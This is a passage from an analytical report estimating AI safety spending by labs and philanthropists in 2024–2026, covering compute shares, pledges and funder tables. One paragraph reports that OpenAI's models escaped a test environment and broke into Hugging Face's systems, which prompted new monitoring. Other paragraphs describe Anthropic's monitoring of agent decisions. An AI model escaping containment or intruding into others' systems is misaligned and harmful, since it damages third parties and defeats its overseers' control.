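A hypothetical example shows roughly how large the error is. A researcher earns $300,000 and keeps 64 AI chips busy all year, at $2 per chip per hour. The chips cost $1.12 million (64 × 8,760 hours × $2). Together with twice the salary, the total is $1.72 million, or 5.7 times the salary. With 640 chips, it would be about 39 times the salary, and the number of staff would be almost useless for estimating the cost. Labs also pay their staff partly in shares, which a salary figure leaves out.

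The payroll method is more useful for tracking growth. CEA's 2016 figure for companies, also based on headcounts, was $1.6 million, and the $32 million estimate about seven years later is twenty times that. Neither figure includes much compute, so the increase mostly reflects larger teams and higher pay.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team was supposed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" on the problem over the four years.

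The pledge amounts to much less than a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, because the words "to date" fix the amount at the July 2023 level and the company's computing power was growing fast. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year when it made the promise, doubled that total each year, and set aside 20 units every year.

| Year of the pledge | Total compute | Set aside for the pledge | Share of the total |
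|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Second | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Third | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Fourth | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| All four | 1,500 | 80 | 5.3% |

A promise of 20 percent of each year's compute would have come to 300 units, nearly four times as much. OpenAI's promise could also be read more narrowly, as 20 units in total (five a year), or 1.3 percent of the compute in the table.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Some of the team's members moved to other research groups at OpenAI, so safety spending continued after the team was disbanded.

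Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. The company had not published how much compute it had secured, so outsiders could not tell what 20 percent amounted to. Without a published schedule, it could have given the team almost nothing in the first year and said that most of the compute would come later. It also did not define which work would count, so it could have included research that other teams were already doing.

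An annual total should therefore exclude OpenAI's pledge. The company made it to one of its own departments, which it was free to close. A grant from Coefficient Giving also runs over several years, but its amount is published and an outside recipient would notice if the money didn't arrive.

### Counting publications

Anyone can count a lab's published research, so it can serve as a rough substitute for budget figures. In January 2026 an analyst collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The analyst used a language model to classify each title as safety, capabilities or other, then estimated how the share of safety work had changed at each company. The share had clearly fallen at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety, while it had risen at OpenAI and perhaps slightly at DeepMind.

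Some of that fall comes from the analyst using only Anthropic's main research page. The company also has a separate site for alignment research, and a commenter listed 15 posts that appear only there. If 40 percent of the 86 posts were about safety, adding those 15 would raise the share to 49 percent. The analyst also suggested that Anthropic's product and capabilities teams might have begun to publish more.

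The larger difficulty is that labs keep much of their capabilities research secret because it would help competitors. Safety research would help them less, so labs are more willing to publish it. If a lab completes 20 safety projects and 180 capabilities projects, and publishes all 20 safety projects but only 20 of the capabilities projects, half its publications are about safety but only a tenth of its projects are. DeepMind's figures have a different bias. Its safety share looks small because it publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its main AI models.

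Publications also vary widely in cost. A blog post about a week's experiment counts as much as a paper that took ten people a year. The counts might show a large change in one company's direction if its publishing habits stayed the same, but they cannot be used to estimate spending in dollars.

Headcounts avoid some of these problems but have others. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, a count of that team would have fallen to zero, even if everyone who stayed had continued the same research under another manager. People who spend only part of their time on safety are also hard to count, because companies seldom publish how employees divide their time.

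### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research compute is the computing power that a lab uses for research and development, excluding what it uses to serve customers.

The estimate appeared in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that labs report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic published it days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic chose compute partly because it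 is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Chips are expensive, and a lab can log what each one is doing much more easily than it can log how researchers spend their time.

So the 6 percent is a ratio:

Safety share = compute used for safety work / all research compute

Anthropic used nearly 16 times as much compute for other research and development as for safety research. Safety research's share was smaller when measured against all of the company's compute, including what serves customers. If research and development took half of the total, for instance, safety research took 3 percent.

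The ratio leaves out salaries, which probably makes safety look like a smaller part of Anthropic's effort than it is. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. For example, studying how a finished model works can take far fewer chips than training it. Suppose a lab spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on research staff, and safety takes 6 percent of the compute and 15 percent of the staff costs. Safety then costs $390 million, or 7.8 percent of the research budget. The staff figures are invented, but because compute makes up so much of the budget, even a much larger share of staff costs would change the overall percentage only moderately.

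Staff costs may also become less important as AI does more of the research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. On Anthropic's scale, "led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. If the same thing happens in safety research, some spending will move from salaries to compute. An estimate like McAleese's would then miss a growing share of the cost, and the compute share would become a better guide.

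### What the stock market filing adds

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. In the passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute a "fungible" pool, meaning that the same chips can serve customers at one time and run safety experiments at another. This can make a safety budget hard to separate from other spending.

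This makes it difficult to draw up a separate safety budget. Anthropic can know what it paid for all its chips without knowing how much of that went to safety, so it has to divide the bill according to usage. The July estimate required this for one week. A figure for a whole year would require a year of usage records and a rule for how to count idle chips.

The filing also states that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty sets no minimum budget for safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives no figure for safety spending among his ten main takeaways in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In the first, he argues that the company is playing down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make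 real sacrifices to avoid them. A company about to sell shares has a reason to do this, since investors may see safety spending as money that could have gone into products. Anthropic has the opposite incentive in its publications on AI policy, so its public statements are a poor guide to its safety budget.

Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. These contracts run over several years, so they don't belong in an annual figure. But even a one-point error in the percentage assigned to safety would change the estimate of safety spending under them by about $8 billion.

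### From a share to dollars

Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. Six percent of that is $246 million, or about $250 million. The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- The share in one week of July 2026 was also the average share in 2025.
- An hour of safety compute cost as much as an hour of other research compute.
- The $4.1 billion covers all research compute and nothing else.

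The first assumption is the weakest. A share of 3 percent in 2025 would give $123 million, and 10 percent would give $410 million. Rounding matters much less, since anything between 5.5 and 6.5 percent rounds to 6, which gives a range of $226 million to $267 million. If safety teams tended to get older, cheaper chips, the second assumption would fail and $246 million would be too high.

For 2026 the starting point is less convenient. Anthropic reportedly spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, but that includes the cost of serving customers. The calculation therefore needs one more number, the share of the spending that went to research:

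Safety compute = total compute spending × research share × 6 percent

The next table rounds the spending to $10 billion and tries three values for the research share.

| Research share | Research compute in the quarter | Safety compute in the quarter | Safety compute at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3.0 billion | $180 million | $0.7 billion |
| 50% | $5.0 billion | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
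| 73% (upper case) | $7.3 billion | $438 million | $1.8 billion |

The 30 and 50 percent cases are illustrative round numbers. The upper case leaves only $2.7 billion for customers, internal use and everything else. Anthropic's business had grown very quickly by then, so the true share may well have been lower. "Infrastructure" could also include items that aren't strictly compute, such as network equipment for data centres, which is another reason to prefer the lower rows.

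Even the first row gives a yearly rate almost three times the estimate for 2025. The increase reflects only Anthropic's much larger compute purchases, because the calculation applies the same 6 percent safety share to both years. If that share fell as the total grew, safety spending rose more slowly than the table implies, and it may not have risen at all. Checking this would require the safety share for at least one week in 2025.

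All these figures exclude staff costs and grants to outside researchers. Staff costs are probably too large to ignore. If Anthropic had 200 safety researchers who each cost $600,000 a year in pay and benefits (both invented numbers), they would add $120 million, about half of the compute estimate for 2025.

The $246 million estimate for Anthropic's safety compute is probably right to within a factor of two or three. It is nearly eight times McAleese's $32 million estimate for four companies, so the older estimate is out of date even allowing for that error. Part of the difference is real growth between 2023 and 2025, and part is compute that the payroll method left out, but the available figures don't show how much each contributed.

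### One week at one company

Safety's share of compute in a single week can be misleading because labs' use of compute varies over time. Training a large model may occupy a large share of a lab's chips for months before they are free for other uses. Suppose safety research steadily uses 6 units of compute, a large training run uses 50 and other research uses 44. Safety's share is then 6 percent. When the training run ends and its chips go to serving customers, safety's share rises to 12 percent (6 out of the remaining 50), even though safety research uses no more compute than before.

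OpenAI had an interruption of this kind in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company paused reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and meanwhile ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. A snapshot from those two weeks would probably have shown an unusually high safety share, and multiplying that share by a year's research compute would have greatly overstated OpenAI's safety spending.

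Anthropic also chose the week and made the estimate itself. It plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data so they can monitor measures such as this one. If they confirm the share over several months, the yearly estimate will be much more reliable. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down, which is another reason to treat July 2026 as a single observation.

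Applying the 6 percent to other labs would be even less reliable. Anthropic's founders set it up with a focus on safety, so its share could be higher than average. Its share could also be lower than at a company that trains fewer large models, because that company would have less total research spending to divide by. At 6 percent, a lab that spends $20 billion a year on research compute would appear to spend $1.2 billion on safety. By comparison, Coefficient Giving expects its commitments for 2026 to exceed $1 billion. The only evidence for the lab's $1.2 billion would be a week's records from a different company.

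Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that frontier labs regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The purpose is to let companies prove that they are slowing down, but the reports would also show whether the 6 percent was typical for Anthropic and how other companies compare.

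### Safety work and capabilities work

Even with perfect records of every chip, someone would still have to decide which work counts as safety, and that decision can change the total a lot, as OpenAI's monitoring shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then introduced a new system to monitor its riskiest work. According to Constantin, the system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI won't pass that cost on to customers.

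This is easy to misread as 20 percent of OpenAI's compute. The actual amount depends on how much of the company's work the system covers. For an imaginary lab with $10 billion of compute before monitoring, the possibilities look like this:

| Share of compute that the monitoring covers | Cost of the covered work | Added cost of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 25% | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
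| 50% | $5.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

There is a good argument for counting the money spent on monitoring as safety spending. The monitoring exists to prevent harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, a central concern of AI safety, and the lab would save the full amount by turning it off. But monitoring is also a running cost of developing powerful models. A lab that trains more of them needs more monitoring, so if monitoring counted, the lab's safety spending would rise with the risk it creates. Monitoring also produces little new knowledge that other developers could use.

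Monitoring is best reported on a separate line. Philanthropic funding mostly pays for research, policy and training people. Some of that is fairly similar to a lab's safety research, but none of it is a real equivalent to monitoring. If one lab included monitoring in its safety share and another left it out, the first lab's share could look several times larger just because of the difference in accounting.

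The same question applies to Anthropic. In August 2026 it monitored more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and sent around 50 of them to human reviewers. Checking on this scale uses a lot of compute. If the 6 percent figure includes that compute, the share for safety research is lower than 6 percent, and if it doesn't, Anthropic's total spending on safety is higher than the estimates above.

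Spending on safety research is hard to separate from other research spending because one project can make a model both safer and more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI researchers helped develop it as a way to make AI systems do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into popular products. A lab could honestly count its cost as spending on either safety or product development.

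In November 2026 two groups of researchers tried to draw the line for a different purpose, which was to limit the compute companies spend on making AI more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) wanted a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that companies could not evade by relabelling their work. They noted that counting everything a company does as capabilities would meet both requirements, but they preferred to exempt some work, including "narrow safety activities", so that companies could use their remaining compute to improve safety. In doubtful cases, they preferred to count harmless work as capabilities rather than let useful capabilities work escape the limit.

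Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, separate safety work from capabilities work in a similar way. They count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and they accept that a precise definition is hard to give. Under their rule, training on human feedback would presumably be capabilities work.

These rules suit a limit on AI development, where the serious mistake is to miss capabilities work. When used to total funding, they give a low estimate of safety spending because they count every project that advances both safety and capabilities as capabilities work. Counting all such projects as safety would give a high estimate. An analyst could reasonably report both estimates, or split the cost of mixed projects, as CEA did for mixed organisations in 2017.

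Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company's disclosure that shows the effect. In it, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute, other research 4 percent, and automated checks for misuse by customers another 4 percent. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. The next table applies different rules to a company with this breakdown and $10 billion of compute. The first row assumes that half of the other research has some effect on capabilities. The last row assumes that an eighth of the capabilities research also has a safety purpose.

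| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the other research | 2% | $0.2 billion |
| All of the other research | 4% | $0.4 billion |
| Other research and misuse checks | 8% | $0.8 billion |
| Other research, misuse checks and mixed projects | 16% | $1.6 billion |

The company does the same work in every row, but the highest figure is eight times the lowest. In the second row, safety takes 5.9 percent of research compute (4 out of 68), almost exactly Anthropic's estimate. The numbers are illustrative, so the match doesn't confirm anything about Anthropic, but it suggests that a company that publishes a figure of 6 percent could also report a much higher or lower one for the same work.

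The reported shares will also become harder to interpret if governments or companies adopt a limit on capabilities work. Companies would then have a strong reason to classify doubtful projects as safety, which could raise the safety share without any change in the research. The share would also rise if companies complied by cutting capabilities research. In a second hypothetical disclosure, Dean and Larsen cut capabilities research to 20 percent of all compute. If safety research stayed at 4 percent of all compute, its share of research compute would rise from about 6 percent to 17 percent with no increase in safety spending.

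Auditors could catch some of the relabelling. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random with larger projects more likely to appear. They think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. Auditors could then tell whether a company had cut its capabilities research from two thirds of its compute to a fifth. But if the error is a share of all compute, it is larger than the 4 percent that safety research takes in their example.

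## Philanthropic giving in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving published its totals for AI safety. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures are more complete than what outsiders can get from the grant database, but the only kinds of work Coefficient Giving names in them are technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

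### What the totals cover

The totals exclude biosecurity, which Coefficient Giving reports separately at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 up to September. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also gives a figure for technical safety alone, which can be subtracted from the total to find the amount for other AI safety work.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
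|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 46 | 157 | 3.4 times |
| Everything else in the total | 122 | 194 | 1.6 times |
| Total commitments | 168 | 351 | 2.1 times |

Giving to technical safety grew fastest because staff concluded in early 2025 that better AI models had made safety experiments more productive, and that the field now lacked money and people more than promising ideas. They issued a detailed call for proposals, simplified the approval of grants under it, and made more than 200 technical grants that year.

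It is unclear whether "everything else" includes policy. Coefficient Giving says its AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, covers policy, technical research, fieldbuilding and special projects in case very powerful AI arrives soon. The public database lists $324.3 million from this fund for 2025. That is about 92 percent of the money if the $351 million includes policy, and a smaller share if it doesn't, which is also plausible.

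The organisation's structure also leaves it unclear whether the September totals include policy grants. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) reports that Watney took over US AI policy and a fund for economic growth in July. The September totals come from the head of AI safety and biosecurity, who may well have left out Watney's grants. But the same announcement uses the $68 million grant to Epoch AI as an example of growth, and Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the governance team, was one of the two people who recommended that grant. The totals therefore probably include at least some of the governance team's money. If they leave out most policy grants, Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety in the middle scope is higher than its published figures.

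### Larger and faster grants

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Staff time was short, and some teams planned to use it to set up organisations that could spend much more money in 2027 and 2028.

By May the plans were much larger. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2026) in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected Good Ventures alone to make about $1 billion in AI grants during 2026. In the same month, Coefficient Giving (2026) used the same round figure for AI safety and biological risks combined. By September it expected over $1 billion for AI safety, excluding biosecurity, so either the plan had grown again or the May figures were rough.

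Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for the urgency. First, many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, possibly within a few years. The head of the programme also expects it sooner now, influenced by rapid progress in AI, the leading companies' revenue growth and daily use of the models. Second, a wave of new donors may be coming. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years, and a larger field could make better use of the new money.

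Individual grants have become much larger. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Redwood Research received $36 million in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), and less than a year later Coefficient Giving staff recommended the two-year grant of more than $70 million. Decisions are also quicker. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and the $10 million grant for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's institute took 12 days from the first conversation.

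The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that plans to do rigorous alignment research on a large scale. That is slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to all technical safety work in 2025. Resolution merged with an existing research group, Timaeus. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) traces Timaeus back to $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors in August 2023. The announcement of the $160 million doesn't say what period the grant covers, so outsiders cannot convert it into a yearly amount. A count of commitments would include all of it in 2026.

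The amount of research will probably grow more slowly than these sums. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget more for computing power and to raise salaries so that they can compete with AI companies for staff. A research group that doubles its budget this way may employ only a few more people.

### Why the 2024 count was so low

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by McAleese, lists $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy in 2024, its largest entry. That is only 38 percent of the $168 million that Open Philanthropy later reported, and the $104.4 million difference is almost as large as McAleese's total for all funders.

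Missing technical grants explain little of the gap. The database already contained $28 million in technical grants about two months before the end of 2024, and the final figure was $46 million. If McAleese counted those $28 million, he missed at most $18 million in technical grants, so at least $86 million of the gap must be in security and fieldbuilding.

Differences in scope probably matter most there. Much of the fieldbuilding money comes from a team that works on global catastrophic risks in general, and its calls for proposals also cover events about effective altruism. A search for AI grants could easily miss this team's entries. Some of them may also be too general to fit McAleese's definition of AI safety. If so, he was right to leave them out, and the $168 million figure uses a wider definition than his.

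Unpublished grants are another likely cause, since Open Philanthropy generally kept other donors' grants out of the database. Those donors supplied 15 percent of its giving overall. If they supplied the same share of the $168 million, about $25 million would never have appeared. Similarly, the technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, but the database has only 189 entries for the whole AI fund that year, so staff must have combined some grants, withheld them or filed them elsewhere.

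Timing made these problems worse, because McAleese counted as early as January 2025. The *Bulletin*'s figure of $324.3 million for 2025 comes from a check in October 2026, when the database was much closer to the funder's own total. Running McAleese's program on the current database would show how much of the 2024 gap came from delay.

McAleese's chart also leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants to LTFF to avoid counting them twice. Those grants came to $3.1 million in 2023, so they explain only a few million dollars of the gap. If he also left Open Philanthropy's LTFF grants out of the 2024 table, they don't need to be subtracted again, and his total after removing double counting is $108.7 million instead of $107.1 million.

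The next table replaces the weakest figures in his 2024 total, in millions of dollars.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| McAleese's total for 2024 | 111.2 |
| Coefficient Giving's own figure instead of $63.6 million | +104.4 |
| SFF at $27 million instead of $13.2 million | +13.8 |
| Longview's clients, at the middle of the $20–30 million range | +25.0 |
| Revised total, before removing overlaps | 254.4 |

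A better estimate for 2024 is about $250 million, mostly in commitments, including fieldbuilding and perhaps some policy work. The familiar figure of roughly $100 million is based on what an outsider could find in public records soon after the year ended.

Estimates for earlier years may be too low for the same reason. If McAleese had also found only 38 percent of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money for 2023, the true amount would be about $120 million instead of $46 million. The $120 million figure is probably too high, because the 2023 grants had been public for longer when he last revised the guide. 80,000 Hours' estimate of $40 million for 2019 is less vulnerable to this error because it averages three years, only the last of which was recent at the time.

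The error is most serious for growth rates. An analyst who compares McAleese's $63.6 million with Coefficient Giving's $351 million will conclude that the funder's giving rose 5.5-fold in a year, when it roughly doubled by its own figures.

### The funder bulletin

The most useful list of current funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Manifund first published it in the summer of 2026 and has revised it several times. The table combines the summer and 1 November editions, with amounts in millions of dollars. The 2025 column is from the November edition.

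| Funder | 2025 | 2026, summer edition | 2026, November edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 10 | 40 |
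| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | not listed | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 566 | 1,793 | 1,852 |

The summer edition's total for 2025 was about $550 million. Its rows for AISTOF and LTFF have only one amount each, which appears under the wrong year in some copies. LTFF's $3 million is a forecast for 2026. AISTOF's $10 million is the yearly average of the $30 million it had raised over three years, so it could go under either year.

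These totals combine commitments (Coefficient Giving's 2026 figure), recommended grants (SFF), and donations made through a platform (Manifund). The 2025 row for Coefficient Giving is too high because it adds $85.0 million from its general fund for catastrophic risks to the $324.3 million from its AI fund. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million lowers the 2025 total to $508 million.

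Longview's row changed most between the two editions. The firm, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, designs giving strategies for wealthy people and recommends grants to them. It also runs private funds for donors who give more than $100,000. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. The summer figure of $350 million came from a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026:

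($266 million − $89 million) × 2 = $354 million

This assumes that all of the increase was new giving and that the second half of the year would match the first. The starting figure of $89 million looks out of date. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025 and somewhat less than half as much in 2024, which would account for almost all of the $89 million and leave next to nothing for the previous six years. So some of the $177 million increase was probably older money that Longview had not yet added to the website. The *Bulletin* later switched to $200 million, a target from Longview's hiring materials. Longview has since removed the page with the target.

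Even Longview Philanthropy's figure for 2025 is uncertain. Longview first reported over $50 million across all its programmes, including nuclear weapons, and later raised this to over $60 million and then over $75 million. The *Bulletin* uses $60 million for AI safety, though Longview has not published how much of its total went to AI safety.

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its interests, which include animal welfare. Within AI, it focuses on misuse, cooperation between advanced systems, and the possible welfare of AI systems. Its grants range from $100,000 to $15 million, and it finds most of them through its own research.

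The summer edition missed the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries and accepts none from the major AI companies or their employees. It supports AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia, for example through the Singapore AI Safety Hub. According to a job advertisement from August 2026, Astralis had "mobilized" over $60 million so far that year and planned to reach about $100 million by December. The advertisement also gives a goal of $100 million in grants for 2027, so some of the money raised in 2026 may not go out until then. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes a call for proposals worth about $10 million that the foundation runs with Macroscopic, and part of that money could be counted in both rows.

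The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". The *Bulletin* raised the figure to $250 million for the full year. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. By November the foundation had not published a list of the grants. Under a narrow definition of AI safety, the total could be far below $250 million.

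The estimates in the smaller rows also vary in reliability. SFF expected its main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but with Moskovitz as a second donor it recommended more than twice the upper figure. Half of that money came through a track that SFF had expected to distribute only $2 million to $4 million. Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million in its first round and has since announced that the grants are decided. AISTOF's $40 million comes from private communications, while Manifund's own database, Trace, has an estimate of $25 million.

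Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million to 27 academic projects in 2025. The $20 million for 2026 is an estimate, because by November the foundation had not announced any awards from that year's three calls for proposals. The figures for BlueDot and Manifund are full-year estimates extrapolated from what they had given by 1 November. The GTR fund's $10 million is roughly one year of Jan Beckers's €50 million pledge.

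A more cautious estimate counts only the totals each of these funders had reached or announced by the autumn, and uses the 2025 figure for those that had published no suitable figure. It makes an exception for Coefficient Giving's $1 billion forecast, which is supported by months of very large commitments.

| Funder | November forecast | Cautious figure | Basis of the cautious figure |
|---|---|---|---|
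| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 1,000 | Its own forecast in September |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 130 | Grants it was finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | 60 | Same as in 2025 |
| Macroscopic | 100 | 30 | Same as in 2025 |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | 60 | Money mobilised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 64 | 63 | Main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 45 | 45 | Expected size of the first round |
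| AISTOF | 40 | 25 | Trace's estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | 20 | 10 | Same as in 2025 |
| BlueDot Impact | 11 | 9 | Grants up to 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 10 | 8 | Pledge spread over seven years |
| Manifund | 8 | 7 | Donations up to 1 November |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | 4 | 1 | Public database |
| Total, in millions of dollars | 1,852 | 1,448 | |

Philanthropists will therefore probably commit between $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, after subtracting about $50 million in known overlaps. Even the lower figure is roughly three times the 2025 total, and most of the growth comes from organisations that have been in the field for years. The *Bulletin*'s summer edition noted that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in many large donors apart from the OpenAI Foundation.

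### How much depends on one household

Coefficient Giving's share of the total depends on which figures an analyst uses.

| Year | Share as first counted | Share with the revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 57% | 66% |
| 2025 | 72% | 69% |
| 2026, expected | 56% in the summer edition, 54% in November | 69% with the cautious figures |

In the first column, concentration rises sharply in 2025 and falls in 2026. Most of the rise disappears once Coefficient Giving's own figures replace the database counts. The revised share for 2024 may be too high, because McAleese's table has no rows for Macroscopic or AISTOF. The fall in 2026 will happen only if several other funders meet ambitious targets.

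Another way to measure concentration is to divide one by the sum of the squares of all the funders' shares. This gives the number of equally large funders that would be just as concentrated. With Coefficient Giving at $351 million, the result for 2025 is 2.0. For 2026 it is 3.0 based on the November forecasts, even though the list has 13 rows.

Smith reports that most of the $7 billion Coefficient Giving has given away since it began came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other donors provided over $200 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024 and about a fifth of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. If other donors also funded a fifth of its AI safety work, Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about $280 million of the $508 million for 2025, or 55 percent.

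lukeprog expected Good Ventures to give about $1 billion for AI in 2026, not counting money from the dozens of other funders that Coefficient Giving advises. Moskovitz also provided $29.0 million through SFF and offered about $5 million for Lightcone Commons. If those gifts are separate, Moskovitz's household accounts for 56 percent of the November total.

With shares this large, one household's decision can move the whole total. In March, Coefficient Giving still thought its AI giving might stay near the 2025 level. If it had stayed at $351 million, the November total for 2026 would be $1.2 billion instead of $1.85 billion. Halving Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 would remove more money than Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and SFF together expect to give. AI safety received about a third of Coefficient Giving's money in 2025 and will receive about half in 2026, if the organisation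 gives away $2 billion as Smith reports. A decision to favour global health or animal welfare again could reduce AI safety funding even if the couple's wealth did not change and total giving rose.

Some of this dominance could be an illusion, because funders that publish their grants look larger than those that don't. Longview Philanthropy sends the reports on its private funds only to donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects. Astralis had mobilised over $60 million by August 2026 without publishing a total on its own website.

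This explanation is unlikely to hold for 2025, though. The other funders in the table gave $157 million that year, and funders missing from the table would have had to give another $194 million to bring Coefficient Giving's share below half. The known omissions are much smaller. The Future of Life Institute gave $7.1 million in 2025, and Astralis raised and deployed about $30 million in its first 18 months, or roughly $20 million a year. In 2024, incomplete publication made Coefficient Giving's share look smaller, because its own giving was undercounted the most.

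The explanation is more plausible for 2026. If every funder meets its November forecast, another $148 million from unlisted donors would bring Coefficient Giving's share down to half. One more funder the size of Astralis would provide most of that. On the cautious figures, unlisted donors would have to give $552 million.

Grantees also seem to find funding concentrated among a few funders. In a comment on his own post, Muehlhauser said that some organisations Coefficient Giving considers good still have funding gaps, partly because they want a wider range of funders and money from elsewhere is scarcer. Coefficient Giving also advises other AI safety funders, some of whom could give billions. If they follow its recommendations, the field will have more donors but not many more independent judgements about what to fund.

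The donors may also share a financial risk. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. Chen had asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value within two years. One reported an AI model's estimate of 10 percent and would have guessed higher. Such a crash could reduce both men's giving at once, making it harder for SFF or Coefficient Giving to make up for the other's cuts.

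## Combining philanthropy, governments and companies in one total

Only a few analysts have tried to add up what philanthropists, governments and companies spend on AI safety. Their estimates for 2025 range from $133.4 million to $1.25 billion, mostly because they count different funders.

### Published totals

The widest estimate comes from the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that covers AI risk. Its page *Safety Spending at Scale* puts 2025 spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion. Another page, *Expected Value of AI Safety Research*, gives $500 million to $700 million for 2024.

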